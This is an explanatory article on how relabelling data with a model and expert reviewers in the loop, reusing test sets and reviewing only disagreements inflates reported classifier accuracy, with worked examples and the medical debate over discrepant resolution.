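# How relabelling data with a model and an expert in the loop inflates reported classifier accuracy

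## What is iterative relabelling, and what is a held-out score supposed to measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a patch of tissue, or "abusive" or "harmless" for a message. Most classifiers learn from examples that someone has already labelled with a class. Iterative relabelling means using the classifier to find mistakes in those labels. A team trains a model, asks an expert to review the cases where its predictions differ from the labels, changes the labels that the expert judges wrong, and trains a new model on the result. The team often repeats this process.

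Teams judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training, and readers take that figure as a forecast of how the classifier will do on new inputs. If a team relabels the held-out examples along with the training data, the figure can rise without the classifier getting any better.

### One review cycle

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Prediction and analysis of tumor infiltrating lymphocytes across 28 cancers by TILScout*, 2025) wanted a program that recognises immune cells inside tumours. They cut scanned slides into squares 150 pixels wide, and pathologists sorted 90,488 of these patches into three classes. A patch was positive if it had at least one tumour cell and at least three lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), and negative if it had a tumour cell but fewer lymphocytes. Patches with no tumour cell went into a third class. Under this rule, a pathologist who overlooks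 one small dark nucleus can put a patch in the wrong class.

1. The team trained a neural network on patches with the pathologists' labels.
2. The network predicted classes for patches, and the team tabulated the predictions against the labels.
3. The team pulled out the patches where prediction and label differed.
4. Pathologists looked at those patches again and relabelled them.
5. The team divided the corrected collection afresh and trained the network again from scratch.

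One such round is a *review cycle*. The expert who confirms or changes a label during the cycle is the *reviewer*. The *original label* is the label before any cycle, and the *revised label* is the one on file after one or more cycles. *VesiclePy*, a toolbox for analysing electron-microscope images of cells, calls the same loop of annotation, training, prediction and human correction a "training cycle".

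Zhang and colleagues' reviewers did not see the network's answers, but other teams show reviewers the model's answers from the start. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-clinic project in which the model marks suspected lesions on retinal photographs, and ophthalmologists correct the marks instead of drawing their own on unmarked photographs.

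The same loop works on text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI cleaned the data for a filter that detects hateful, violent or sexual messages. The procedure used only the training data, which the team periodically split in two. They trained a model on each part and used it to score the other part. These scores are *out-of-fold predictions*, meaning that they come from a model that never trained on the example in question. A model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones, so its predictions on its own training examples may simply repeat the mistakes. The team flagged each message where prediction and label disagreed, and auditors checked a random portion of the flagged messages. If more than 30% of that portion turned out to be mislabelled, all the flagged messages were relabelled.

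Some teams rank the examples instead of flagging them. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) score each example by how strongly the model's probabilities contradict its current label, minus a measure of the model's uncertainty. Examples where the model confidently predicts a different class from the label rank highest. Ambiguous examples rank lower because they would need several expert opinions to reach a majority. Annotators work down the list, adding new labels to each example until one class has a majority, and stop when the budget runs out. The team can retrain the model on the corrected labels along the way, which changes the ranking of the remaining examples.

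### Why teams work this way

Even famous datasets contain many labelling mistakes. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used for over a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked its 50,000 evaluation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Part of the reason is that each image has a single label, which typically reflects the search query that retrieved the image, whatever else the photograph shows.

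They also had a reason to work in rounds that had little to do with models. They had planned to write the guidelines first and label afterwards, but new edge cases kept turning up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They had to revise class definitions partway through and recheck images labelled early. They conclude that nobody can realistically complete annotation on this scale in one pass.

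Expert labelling also takes a lot of time. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, timed radiologists as they filled in a 14-field form from written scan reports. At about 40 seconds a report, 2,923 reports took 32.8 hours. One widely used public collection holds some 112,000 chest X-rays. Reading each one once at the same pace would take around 1,260 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. This figure gives only the scale, because reading an image is a different job from reading a report. Hospitals can't just buy the extra hours, either. Kim and colleagues point out that ophthalmologists label in the time left after seeing patients, which limits a project to a handful of rounds.

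A team needs some way to guess which labels an expert should check, and a trained model provides one with little extra work. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) describes a project on microscope images in which a crowd of non-specialists provides the first labels, and conflicts between those labels and the model's predictions determine which images a pathologist sees. This is a sensible way to improve training data, but it causes problems when the team also applies it to the data it uses to evaluate the model.

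### What a held-out score estimates

A model can do very well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones, because it has picked up the peculiarities of those examples along with the general pattern. This is called *overfitting*, and it makes accuracy on the training data a poor guide to accuracy on new data. Teams therefore usually divide their labelled data into three parts. The model learns from the *training set*. The team uses the *validation set* during development to choose between model variants and adjust settings. The *test set* is held out of training and used to estimate accuracy on new data. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) add in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* that a team should use the test set only once, on the finished model. After their review cycle, Zhang and colleagues had 72,272 patches for training and 18,216 for validation. Their test set was a further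 9,000 patches from separate slide collections.

Whether a dataset is a validation set or a test set depends on how a team uses it, and the names are unreliable. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, note that much of the literature uses "validation set" to mean the test set. ImageNet's official validation set has long been used as a test set.

Accuracy on a thousand held-out examples can estimate accuracy on millions of future ones, even if we don't know how the model works, provided the thousand are drawn at random from the same population and without reference to the model. Suppose a model would classify 85% of all possible patches correctly. Each of 1,000 patches drawn this way has an 85% chance of being one the model gets right, so the model will get 850 right on average, and chance will typically shift the measured accuracy by about one percentage point.

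A held-out score estimates accuracy on new data only if the model and the test set, including its labels, are independent of each other. If the 1,000 patches helped to shape the model, they are no longer a fair sample of the cases that are easy and hard for it. The labels must also record what each patch shows, regardless of the model's prediction. If they shift towards the model's predictions, the score rises even though no prediction has changed.

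Yang and colleagues borrow a term from software security for what they require of the model, a "non-interference guarantee", which means that the training process must be entirely independent of the evaluation data. They count people's decisions as part of that process, as well as code. Someone who looks at data and then decides how to prepare it, or which algorithm to try, has used that data just as much as a program that computes with it. Such a person is central to a review cycle.

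### Leakage, and the traffic in the other direction

*Leakage* means building a model with information about the test set that would not be available for new data. Definitions vary. An early paper, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), refers to information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Apicella and colleagues note that no formal definition is widely accepted, and informally describe leakage as training a model on information it should not have had, which distorts the evaluation. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) trace the problem through 17 scientific fields and explain why it usually makes a model look better than it is. A model with access to the test data learns relationships that hold in that data but not in further data from the same source.

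Leakage in a review cycle can be indirect. For example, a pathologist might review the test patches that the model got wrong and notice that many show folded tissue, so the team adds two hundred folded patches to the training set. None of the added patches come from the test set, and the next model may well handle folds better everywhere. But because the team chose this fix by studying errors on this test set, the improvement will tend to look larger there than on fresh slides.

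Information can also pass the other way, from the model's output into the test labels. In the clearest case, *Phenotyping Alfalfa (Medicago sativa L.) Root Structure Architecture* relabelled test images that the model had misclassified and then tested it again. The same thing happened less directly in *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations*, a project on protein tangles in brain tissue. The model marked many tangles that were missing from a trained novice's annotations. Many of these looked plausible, so an expert annotated the data again, and some then counted as correct detections. The expert may have been right each time, but the team reopened the labels because of the model's predictions. Predictions can also influence labels without any disagreement if annotators see them as they work. Volkov and colleagues displayed model suggestions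 beside each image and list among their limitations that these may nudge labelling decisions.

By the definition above, only the first kind of traffic is leakage. The second changes the test labels but not the model, so it can raise the score of even a model frozen before relabelling began. The two often occur together, since one cycle may both retrain the model and revise the test labels. If the score then rises from one cycle to the next, the cause may be a better model, leakage, or test labels revised to agree more with the model, and the score alone doesn't show which.

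### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

So far "accuracy" has meant two different quantities. *True accuracy*, written *a*, is the share of test examples on which the model gives the correct class. *Measured accuracy*, written *R*, is the share on which the model agrees with the current label. A team wants to know *a* but can compute only *R*. The two are equal if every label is correct.

Suppose a two-class task has a test set of 1,000 items. The model classifies 850 of them correctly, and 920 of the labels are correct.

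| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 782 | 68 | 850 |
| **Model wrong** | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

True accuracy is 850 out of 1,000, or 85.0%. Measured accuracy is the share of items on which the model and the label agree. They agree on the 782 items where both are right and the 12 where both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer. That makes 794 out of 1,000, or 79.4%.

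The 5.6-point difference has two parts. The model loses credit for 68 correct answers because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) describes this penalty for image benchmarks. The model also gains credit for 12 wrong answers that match a wrong label. The *agreed error*, written *c*, is the share of items on which the model and the original label give the same wrong class, here 1.2%. So *R* = 85.0% − 6.8% + 1.2% = 79.4%.

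In a real project, the team can't see this table. They see 794 agreements and 206 disagreements, and can't tell from the file which disagreements are the model's errors. The disagreements are still a good place to look for wrong labels, because 68 of the 206 are mislabelled, or one in three, compared with 8 in 100 across the whole test set. Someone who reviews only disagreements won't find the 12 wrong labels that the model agrees with, and can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse.

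The four inner numbers assume that the model and the labels err independently. For example, 85% of 92% is 78.2%, which gives the 782. In practice, the errors are often correlated. If the same annotators labelled the training and test sets, the model may have learned their habits and will then repeat their mistakes on items where the test label is also wrong. A measured accuracy of 79.4% with 8% of the labels wrong is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 71.4%, if the model shares all 80 label errors, to 87.4%, if it shares none.

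## How does information about the test set get into training?

Information about the test set can reach a model through its training examples or through decisions people make after looking at the test data. Review cycles make both likely, because an expert studies the model's mistakes and the team then acts on them. In the earlier test set of 1,000 items, the model predicts the correct class for 850, and its prediction differs from the label on 206.

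### Splitting the data afresh after each cycle

After a review, a team may pool its data, shuffle it and split it again. Suppose it has 10,000 items and always sets aside a random tenth for testing. About 900 of the 1,000 old test items then move into the training set, including about 185 of the 206 the reviewer has just checked. About 900 of the 1,000 new test items were in the training set in the previous cycle.

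How much this matters depends on what the team carries over from one cycle to the next. To save time, the team may continue training the old model instead of starting from scratch, but that model has already trained on 900 of its 1,000 test items. The same overlap arises if the team starts from scratch but keeps scoring on the original 1,000 items to compare cycles. With this overlap, a model that gets 85% of new items right and 99% of those it trained on will score about 97.6% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 85%).

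A team avoids this overlap if it trains from scratch and scores only on the new test set. But it chose its settings and labelling rules in earlier cycles, when most of the items in that set were in training and its experts were studying them, so the project has already used those items. Zhang and colleagues kept their test patches out of the reshuffle by taking them from separate slide collections.

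### Adding corrected test items to the training set

The reviewer goes through the 206 disagreements and finds that the label is wrong in 68 cases and the model in 138. Because expert-checked labels are valuable, the team adds all 206 items to the training set, but it also leaves them in the test set.

Training on the 68 corrected items changes little, because the model already classified them correctly. The model misclassified the other 138, which are now in the training data with the correct labels. If the next model memorises all 138, its score rises by 13.8 points even if it is no better on new items. A real model would memorise only some of them, and the extra training data may also improve its performance on new items, but the score doesn't distinguish that improvement from memorisation.

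Yang and colleagues call this "overlap leakage". It can be harder to spot than a copied file. In *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (2025), Alturayeif and Hassine describe a program that evens out class sizes by computing artificial examples from existing ones. If a team runs it before splitting the data, some training examples will be computed partly from test items. Yang and colleagues automatically checked more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents that combine code and its results) and found overlap leakage or one of two related faults in nearly 30% of them. Their tool traces data through code, so it would miss corrected test items that a reviewer pastes into the training file by hand.

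### Leaving near-duplicates of test items in training

Copies of test items left in the training set can leak information even after the items themselves are removed. A *near-duplicate group* is a set of examples so alike that they must all go on the same side of a split, such as copies and crops of one photograph, or scans of one patient. A model that has memorised one member of the group will often give the same answer for the rest.

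In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much such copies can add to a score. They collected 328,239 photographs of data-centre hardware, such as hard drives and network cards, to train classifiers that sort retired parts into 24 classes, plus one for anything else. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, produced most of the training labels. Eight human annotators labelled the test set, and 9,761 of its images have a settled class.

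Resellers often reuse a photograph at another size or with their own watermark. The team therefore reduced each photograph to a 64-bit code, with similar codes for similar-looking images, and grouped photographs whose codes differed from a central image's code in at most 6 bits. They kept each group entirely on one side of the train-test split. If they had split individual images at random, 75% of test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

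For the experiment, they put back into training the 10,955 near-duplicates of test images they had withheld, which matched 37% of the test set. They then trained the same type of network again and left the test set unchanged. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points when scored against labels from the vision-language model, but by less than 0.1 points, from a base of 64.3%, when scored against the human labels. Even on the 3,588 test images that now had a near-duplicate in training, accuracy against the human labels rose only from 67.3% to 67.6%, which is within the margin of error.

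They trained the leaky network only once, and repeat runs of their classifiers varied by up to 0.4 points, so they could have missed a small effect on the human labels. A second measure, macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, rose by 1.3 points, which may be a sign of such an effect. The 3.0-point rise on model-made labels is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

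The two scores moved so differently because a network that memorises a duplicated image reproduces its group's label, right or wrong. Suppose the vision-language model mistakes a network card for a storage controller in one photograph. It will tend to make the same mistake in a resized copy. A network that memorises the training copy then repeats the mistake on the test copy, which is scored as correct if the test label is also model-made. Against a human label, memorising helps only when the group's label is right, and the vision-language model's labels matched the human ones on just 66% of test images. The network already matched the human labels about that often without any copies, so memorising could add almost nothing. If the whole 3.0-point rise came from the 37% of images with copies, accuracy on those images rose by about 8 points.

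The human labels were not fully independent of the model either. Annotators saw three suggested classes with every image, and for 90.6% of the images the top suggestion was the vision-language model's own answer. If the suggestions influenced the annotators, the human labels contain some of the model's mistakes. That would have made the two results more similar, so the real difference may be larger than the team measured.

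Near-duplicates of test items in the training set can inflate accuracy even if humans label the test set perfectly. They had little effect here because the training labels were poor. A relabelling project cleans up its training labels, so a memorised copy will usually supply the right answer. Suppose 37% of test items have a copy in training, 95% of those copies have the right label, and the model gets 85% of new items right. If it memorises every copy, its accuracy rises by 10 points on the 37%, or 3.7 points overall.

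### Rewriting class definitions after studying test errors

Suppose reviewers study the test errors on a task like that of Zhang and colleagues, where the class depends on the number of lymphocytes in a patch. They find that many of the errors involve lymphocytes cut off by the edge of the patch, so they decide to count a cell only if more than half of it is visible, and they relabel the training set by this rule. The training labels now depend on what the reviewers learned from the test patches, even though no test patch was used in training.

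The new rule may well be an improvement, and Volkov and colleagues also had to change definitions partway through. But the reviewers wrote the rule to settle the difficult cases in one test set, where such cases may be more common than elsewhere or may happen to suit the rule. There would be no leakage if they had found the cut-off cells among the training errors instead.

For example, two equally sensible wordings of a rule might give different answers on 40 patches in a test set of 1,000. On new data, a model trained under either wording would get half of such patches right. On these 40, the model trained under the first wording happens to get 25 right, and the model trained under the second gets 15. A team that picks the first wording for this reason gains 5 patches over the average of 20 by luck, which adds half a percentage point to its reported accuracy.

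Choices informed by the test set can inflate accuracy by much more than half a point. Yang and colleagues showed this by generating 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns each and assigning every row one of two classes at random, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. They picked the 25 columns that best matched the classes across all 200 rows, and then split off a test set. The classifier scored 76%, even though it never trained on a test row. Luck can raise accuracy far less in a choice between two wordings than in a choice among 10,000 columns. But reviewers who have read 206 errors and rewritten a dozen definitions have made many choices, and nobody has counted the alternatives they rejected.

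### Choosing a model, or the moment to stop, by the test score

A team can leak information without changing the training data if it uses the test score to decide which model to keep. With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 85%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. Suppose the team tries 20 variants that each have a true accuracy of 85% and make their mistakes independently. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score about 87.1%, which is 2.1 points above its true accuracy.

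The excess depends more on the size of the test set than on the number of variants. The table gives the average excess, in percentage points, for the best of several independent variants, again with a true accuracy of 85%.

| Variants | 200 test items | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Real variants gain less because they tend to fail on the same items. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If *A* is this rate of agreement and all the variants are 85% accurate, the excess is multiplied by √((1 − *A*) / (2 × 0.85 × 0.15)). Successive versions of one model may well agree on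 95% of items, and the best of 20 would then score about 0.9 points too high instead of 2.1.

Using the test score to decide when to stop has a similar effect. Suppose a team runs cycles until the score reaches 87%, while the true accuracy stays at 85%. Each independent attempt has about a 4% chance of reaching 87% by luck, so the team has a 54% chance of reaching it within 20 attempts. The chance is lower if the models are similar, because the attempts are then not independent. The project on protein tangles in brain tissue used its holdout score this way.

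### When each model depends on the last result

These calculations assume that the team fixed its variants in advance. In a review cycle, it builds each model after seeing how the last one did on the test set. This is *adaptive reuse*. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) expresses it as a formula:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*H*ₜ, *g*(*H*ₜ, *D*))

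Here *H*ₜ is the current model, *D* is the test set, *g* is the feedback the team gets from testing, and *U* is how the team uses the old model and the feedback to make a new model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this feedback makes the new model depend on the test set, so the usual statistics no longer apply.

If a team fixes *T* models in advance, it needs ln(2*T*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²) test items to measure them all to within *ε* of their true accuracy, with at most a *δ* chance of failure. For 20 models, a margin of 2 points and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 8,400 items. If each model depends on the previous model's test result, the simplest way to keep the guarantee is to draw a new test set of that size for each model, which takes about 167,000 items in total.

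*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how even a careful analyst can overestimate a classifier's accuracy by reusing a holdout set. The paper counts checks of a stopping condition and "analyst-in-the-loop decisions" as forms of adaptive reuse. Its experiment used 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two classes assigned at random, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the class in the training set, kept those that showed the same correlation in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. Even a holdout set of 10,000 examples was not large enough to protect against this many checks.

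Test scores alone can reveal information about the hidden labels. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions and see only their scores. An entrant submits many lists of random guesses for a two-class task, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. With 1,000 hidden labels and 100 random lists, the vote will score about 57%, but its expected accuracy on other items is still 50%. When models are chosen adaptively, the error in the score grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas for models fixed in advance it grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

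A review cycle gives the team much more information about the test set than a score does. Accuracy on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so it conveys at most about 10 bits. A list showing which 206 of the 1,000 items the model and the labels disagree on can convey about 730 bits, and the reviewer also sees the items themselves. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the team has received *k* bits about the test set, the chance of a misleading score is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be otherwise. A model chosen without the test set has about a 1 in 250 chance of scoring 3 points too high on our 1,000 items. Eight bits multiply that chance by up to 2⁸, or 256, which raises the limit to about 100%. The score may still be close to the true accuracy after a review, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

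### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Researchers have tuned models on the same public benchmarks for years, so by these arguments the published scores should be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They collected new images from the original sources, repeated the original selection and labelling steps as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new images.

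Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The pattern of these drops doesn't fit the predicted inflation. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test sets, the newer models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning, but they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the best model's lead grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Across all models, each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by selecting the easiest images from their pool.

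Studies that built new test sets to measure the effect of reuse couldn't fully separate it from a change in difficulty. Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison. Entrants submit predictions for a whole test set but see their score on only one part of it, and the score on the hidden part decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no sign of overfitting to the visible part. The best submissions may have overfitted slightly, typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

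Later work mostly agrees. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that reuse was not the main problem, and its authors write that the finding left them "deeply surprised". *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looks at automated searches that pick whichever model settings score highest on validation data. On a separate test set, about 60% of the searches showed no harm from this, but about 40% showed some.

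Three things help explain why the theory looks too pessimistic here. The first is the similarity between models that Mania and colleagues measured. The second is the size of the test set. Mania and colleagues calculate that with ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, researchers could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the true accuracy. The third, Blum and Hardt suggest, is people's habits. They designed an algorithm that releases a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and they prove that this keeps the error small however many models the entrant submits. Someone who uses the test set only to check for clear improvements is in effect doing the same.

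So for a team that picks among a few similar models on a large test set, the inflation is probably well under a point. Review cycles often lack these protections. An expert can check only a limited number of items, so the test sets tend to be small. Roelofs and colleagues found that competitions with a large gap between the two scores usually had test sets that were very small or whose parts were not random samples of the same data. One had only 209 items in the visible part, and in another the organisers had divided brain recordings by person. A reviewer also sees the individual errors, whereas Kaggle entrants saw only scores.

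The more basic difference is that nobody changed the test labels in these studies. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test labels stayed the same for every model, and Kaggle entrants could not alter the hidden labels, so a model's score could improve only if its predictions changed. In a review cycle the labels can change too, often because the model disagreed with them, and the benchmark studies provide no evidence on how much that adds to a score.

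## How much does the score rise when only disagreements are reviewed?

The effect of label changes on a score is easiest to see when the model stays fixed. Suppose that, after training is finished, a reviewer goes through the test items on which the model and the label disagree, and changes the labels that look wrong. The model's predictions and true accuracy stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the labels.

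Medical laboratories use *disagreement-only review* to evaluate new diagnostic tests, and call it *discrepant resolution* or *discrepant analysis*. The new test corresponds to the model, an older test supplies the labels, and a third test settles the cases where the first two disagree. In the 1990s statisticians worked out how this affects a test's reported performance, and most of their results carry over to classifiers.

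### Why the score can only rise

When the reviewer accepts the model's prediction, a disagreement becomes an agreement. If the reviewer keeps the original label or picks a third class, the item remains a disagreement. An agreement cannot become a disagreement, because the reviewer sees only the items on which the model and the label disagree. The model's measured accuracy therefore rises or stays the same, however good or bad the reviewer is.

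The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that even settling disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. On the 1,000 test items from earlier, the model and the labels disagree on 206. Coin flips would change about 103 of those labels to match the model, raising measured accuracy from 79.4% to 89.7%. They would correct 34 of the 68 wrong labels among the disagreements but spoil 69 of the 138 right ones, so the number of correct labels would fall from 920 to 885.

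### A formula for the score after review

The size of the rise depends partly on how often the reviewer wrongly sides with the model. The *wrong-acceptance rate*, written α, is the probability that a reviewer accepts a model prediction that is wrong. Assume for now that the reviewer never rejects a correct prediction. The test items then fall into three groups:

- The model is right on a share *a* of the items. All of these end up as agreements, because either the label was already right or the reviewer corrects it.
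- On a share *c*, the model and the original label give the same wrong class. Nobody reviews these items, so they stay agreements.
- On the remaining share, 1 − *a* − *c*, the model is wrong and the label differs from its prediction. The reviewer sees all of these and accepts a fraction α of them.

Adding up the agreements gives the measured accuracy after one review:

*R* = *a* + *c* + α(1 − *a* − *c*)

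The terms after *a* count wrong predictions as correct. In the 1,000-item test set, *a* is 85.0% and *c* is 1.2%, which leaves 13.8% for the third group. A perfect reviewer, with an α of 0, corrects the 68 wrong labels and leaves the other 138 disagreements as they are, so measured accuracy is 86.2%. A reviewer with an α of 0.2 also accepts about 28 of the 138 wrong predictions, which raises the score to 89.0%. The value 0.2 is illustrative, and finding out how often real reviewers accept wrong predictions would take an experiment.

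Real reviewers also reject some correct predictions. Let β be the probability that they do so, and *d* the share of items on which the model is right and the label is wrong, here 6.8%. Each rejection leaves a wrong label in place and costs the model a point it deserved, so the formula becomes:

*R* = *a* + *c* + α(1 − *a* − *c*) − β*d*

If β is 10% and α is still 0.2, the score is 88.3% instead of 89.0%. Rejecting correct predictions reduces the inflation, but at the same α the reviewer would have to reject 58% of them to bring the score down to the true 85%. The score can't fall below its original 79.4%, which is where it would stay if the reviewer rejected every prediction.

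### Reviewing the same model again

Many projects run several cycles. Each time, the reviewer gets another look at the wrong predictions that survived the last review, and accepts a further fraction α of them. After *n* reviews of an unchanged model, still assuming that the reviewer never rejects a correct prediction, the score is:

*R* = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ(1 − *a* − *c*)

The table follows the 1,000 items through three reviews. The model's true accuracy is 85.0% in every row.

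| | Measured accuracy | Share of labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 79.4% | 92.0% |
| One review, α = 0 | 86.2% | 98.8% |
| One review, α = 0.2 | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Two reviews, α = 0.2 | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Three reviews, α = 0.2 | 92.9% | 92.1% |

When α is 0.2, the first review improves the labels, because the reviewer corrects 68 wrong labels and makes 28 correct ones wrong. After that, no wrong labels are left among the disagreements, so any label the reviewer changes becomes wrong. By the third review, the labels are about as accurate as they were at the start, but the score has risen by 13.5 points. With enough reviews, the score would approach 100%.

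The calculation assumes that each review of an item is independent of earlier ones. If the same expert gives the same answer every time, the score stops at 89.0%. Scores come closer to the calculated figures when different people take turns reviewing, or when the cases are so borderline that one person decides them differently on different days. Marking an item as settled after one review prevents repeated reviews from raising the score, but any correct prediction that the reviewer rejected by mistake stays rejected.

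Only the model whose predictions were compared with the labels gets the full increase in score. Suppose a second model is also 85% accurate but makes its mistakes independently of the first model and of the original labels. Both models score 79.4% before the review. After one review of the first model's disagreements with an α of 0.2, the first model scores 89.0% and the second 82.2%. After three reviews, the second model is back at 79.4%, more than 13 points behind the first. A team that uses labels revised this way to compare its own classifier with an equally accurate competitor's will see a lead that comes entirely from the review.

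### When the model has learned the labellers' mistakes

The agreed error of 1.2% assumes that the model and the labels err independently. It is larger if the same annotators labelled the training and test sets, because the model then repeats their mistakes. The reviewer doesn't see these items because the model and the labels agree on them.

Suppose the model shares half of the 80 label errors, so that *c* is 4%. Before review, it loses credit for 40 right answers and gains credit for 40 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy equals the true accuracy of 85.0%. A perfect reviewer restores credit for the 40 right answers but never sees the 40 wrong ones, because the model and the label agree on them. The score therefore rises to 89.0%, four points too high. A reviewer with an α of 0.2 produced the same score when the errors were independent, so two projects can report the same inflated figure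 for different reasons.

Leakage can also make the model agree with more wrong labels, as it did when Lobandi and colleagues put near-duplicates of test images back into training. Reviewing only disagreements will miss any wrong test label that the model has memorised from a near-duplicate.

Having more classes makes it somewhat less likely that the model and the label agree on a wrong answer. With 1,000 classes, each can be wrong in 999 ways, so their errors will seldom match by chance. But people and models tend to confuse the same similar-looking classes, so the share of items on which both make the same error may still be large.

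### A worked example with 220 patients

The FDA illustrates the problem with made-up results for 220 patients. Each patient takes a new test and an older comparison test. The result of a *reference standard*, the best available method of finding out who has the condition, is treated as the truth. The table gives the number of patients for each combination of results.

| New test | Comparison test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
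|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. In discrepant resolution, the laboratory applies the reference standard only to the nine patients on whom the tests disagree. It finds that the new test was right about eight of them and the comparison test about one. If the laboratory corrects the eight wrong comparison results, agreement rises to 219 patients, or 99.5%.

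The new test is actually right about only 212 patients, or 96.4%. In the other seven agreements, both tests were wrong. Six of those patients have the condition and one doesn't. With *a* = 212/220, *c* = 7/220 and α = 0, the formula gives the same 219/220. The original figure was one patient too low, and the revised one is seven patients too high, even though the referee made no mistakes.

The error is larger for *sensitivity*, the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, than for the overall figure. The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients with the condition, or 86.3%, but the revised results show 45 out of 46, or 97.8%. The difference is large because six of the seven shared errors are missed cases, in a group of only 51 patients. Similarly, when a classifier looks for a rare class, such as abusive messages, its overall accuracy may be only slightly inflated while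 the share of abusive messages it appears to catch is far too high.

The example also shows that real errors could be far from independent. The new test misses 7 of the 51 patients with the condition, and the comparison test misses 11. Six patients are missed by both, whereas we would expect only one or two if the errors were independent. Two tests can easily fail together like this if the same cases, such as patients in an early stage of a disease, are hard for both.

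The FDA tells manufacturers not to present a revised table of this kind, partly because it counts every agreed result as correct without checking any of them. The revised results also have no clear meaning, since they come from the comparison test for some patients and from the reference standard for others. The agency also objects that the new test's own result helps decide which patients get the reference standard, and so helps set the standard by which the new test is judged. The guidance calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test. The agency accepts that an accurate third test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but finding out by how much requires checking at least some of the agreed cases too.

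### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Much of the argument about discrepant analysis concerned chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories used to diagnose it by culture, growing the bacterium from a swab. In the 1990s they began to adopt tests that copy and detect the bacterium's DNA. These tests found infections that culture missed, but a laboratory that scored them against culture had to count each extra infection as a false alarm.

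Errors in the older test can make a good new test look much worse than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity is 98% but appears to be 67.1%. A similar gap appears if 100 of 1,000 people are ill and the older test flags all of them plus 45 healthy people. When the older test is treated as correct, a new test that flags 98 of the ill people and none of those 45 seems to find only 98 of 145 cases, or 67.6%.

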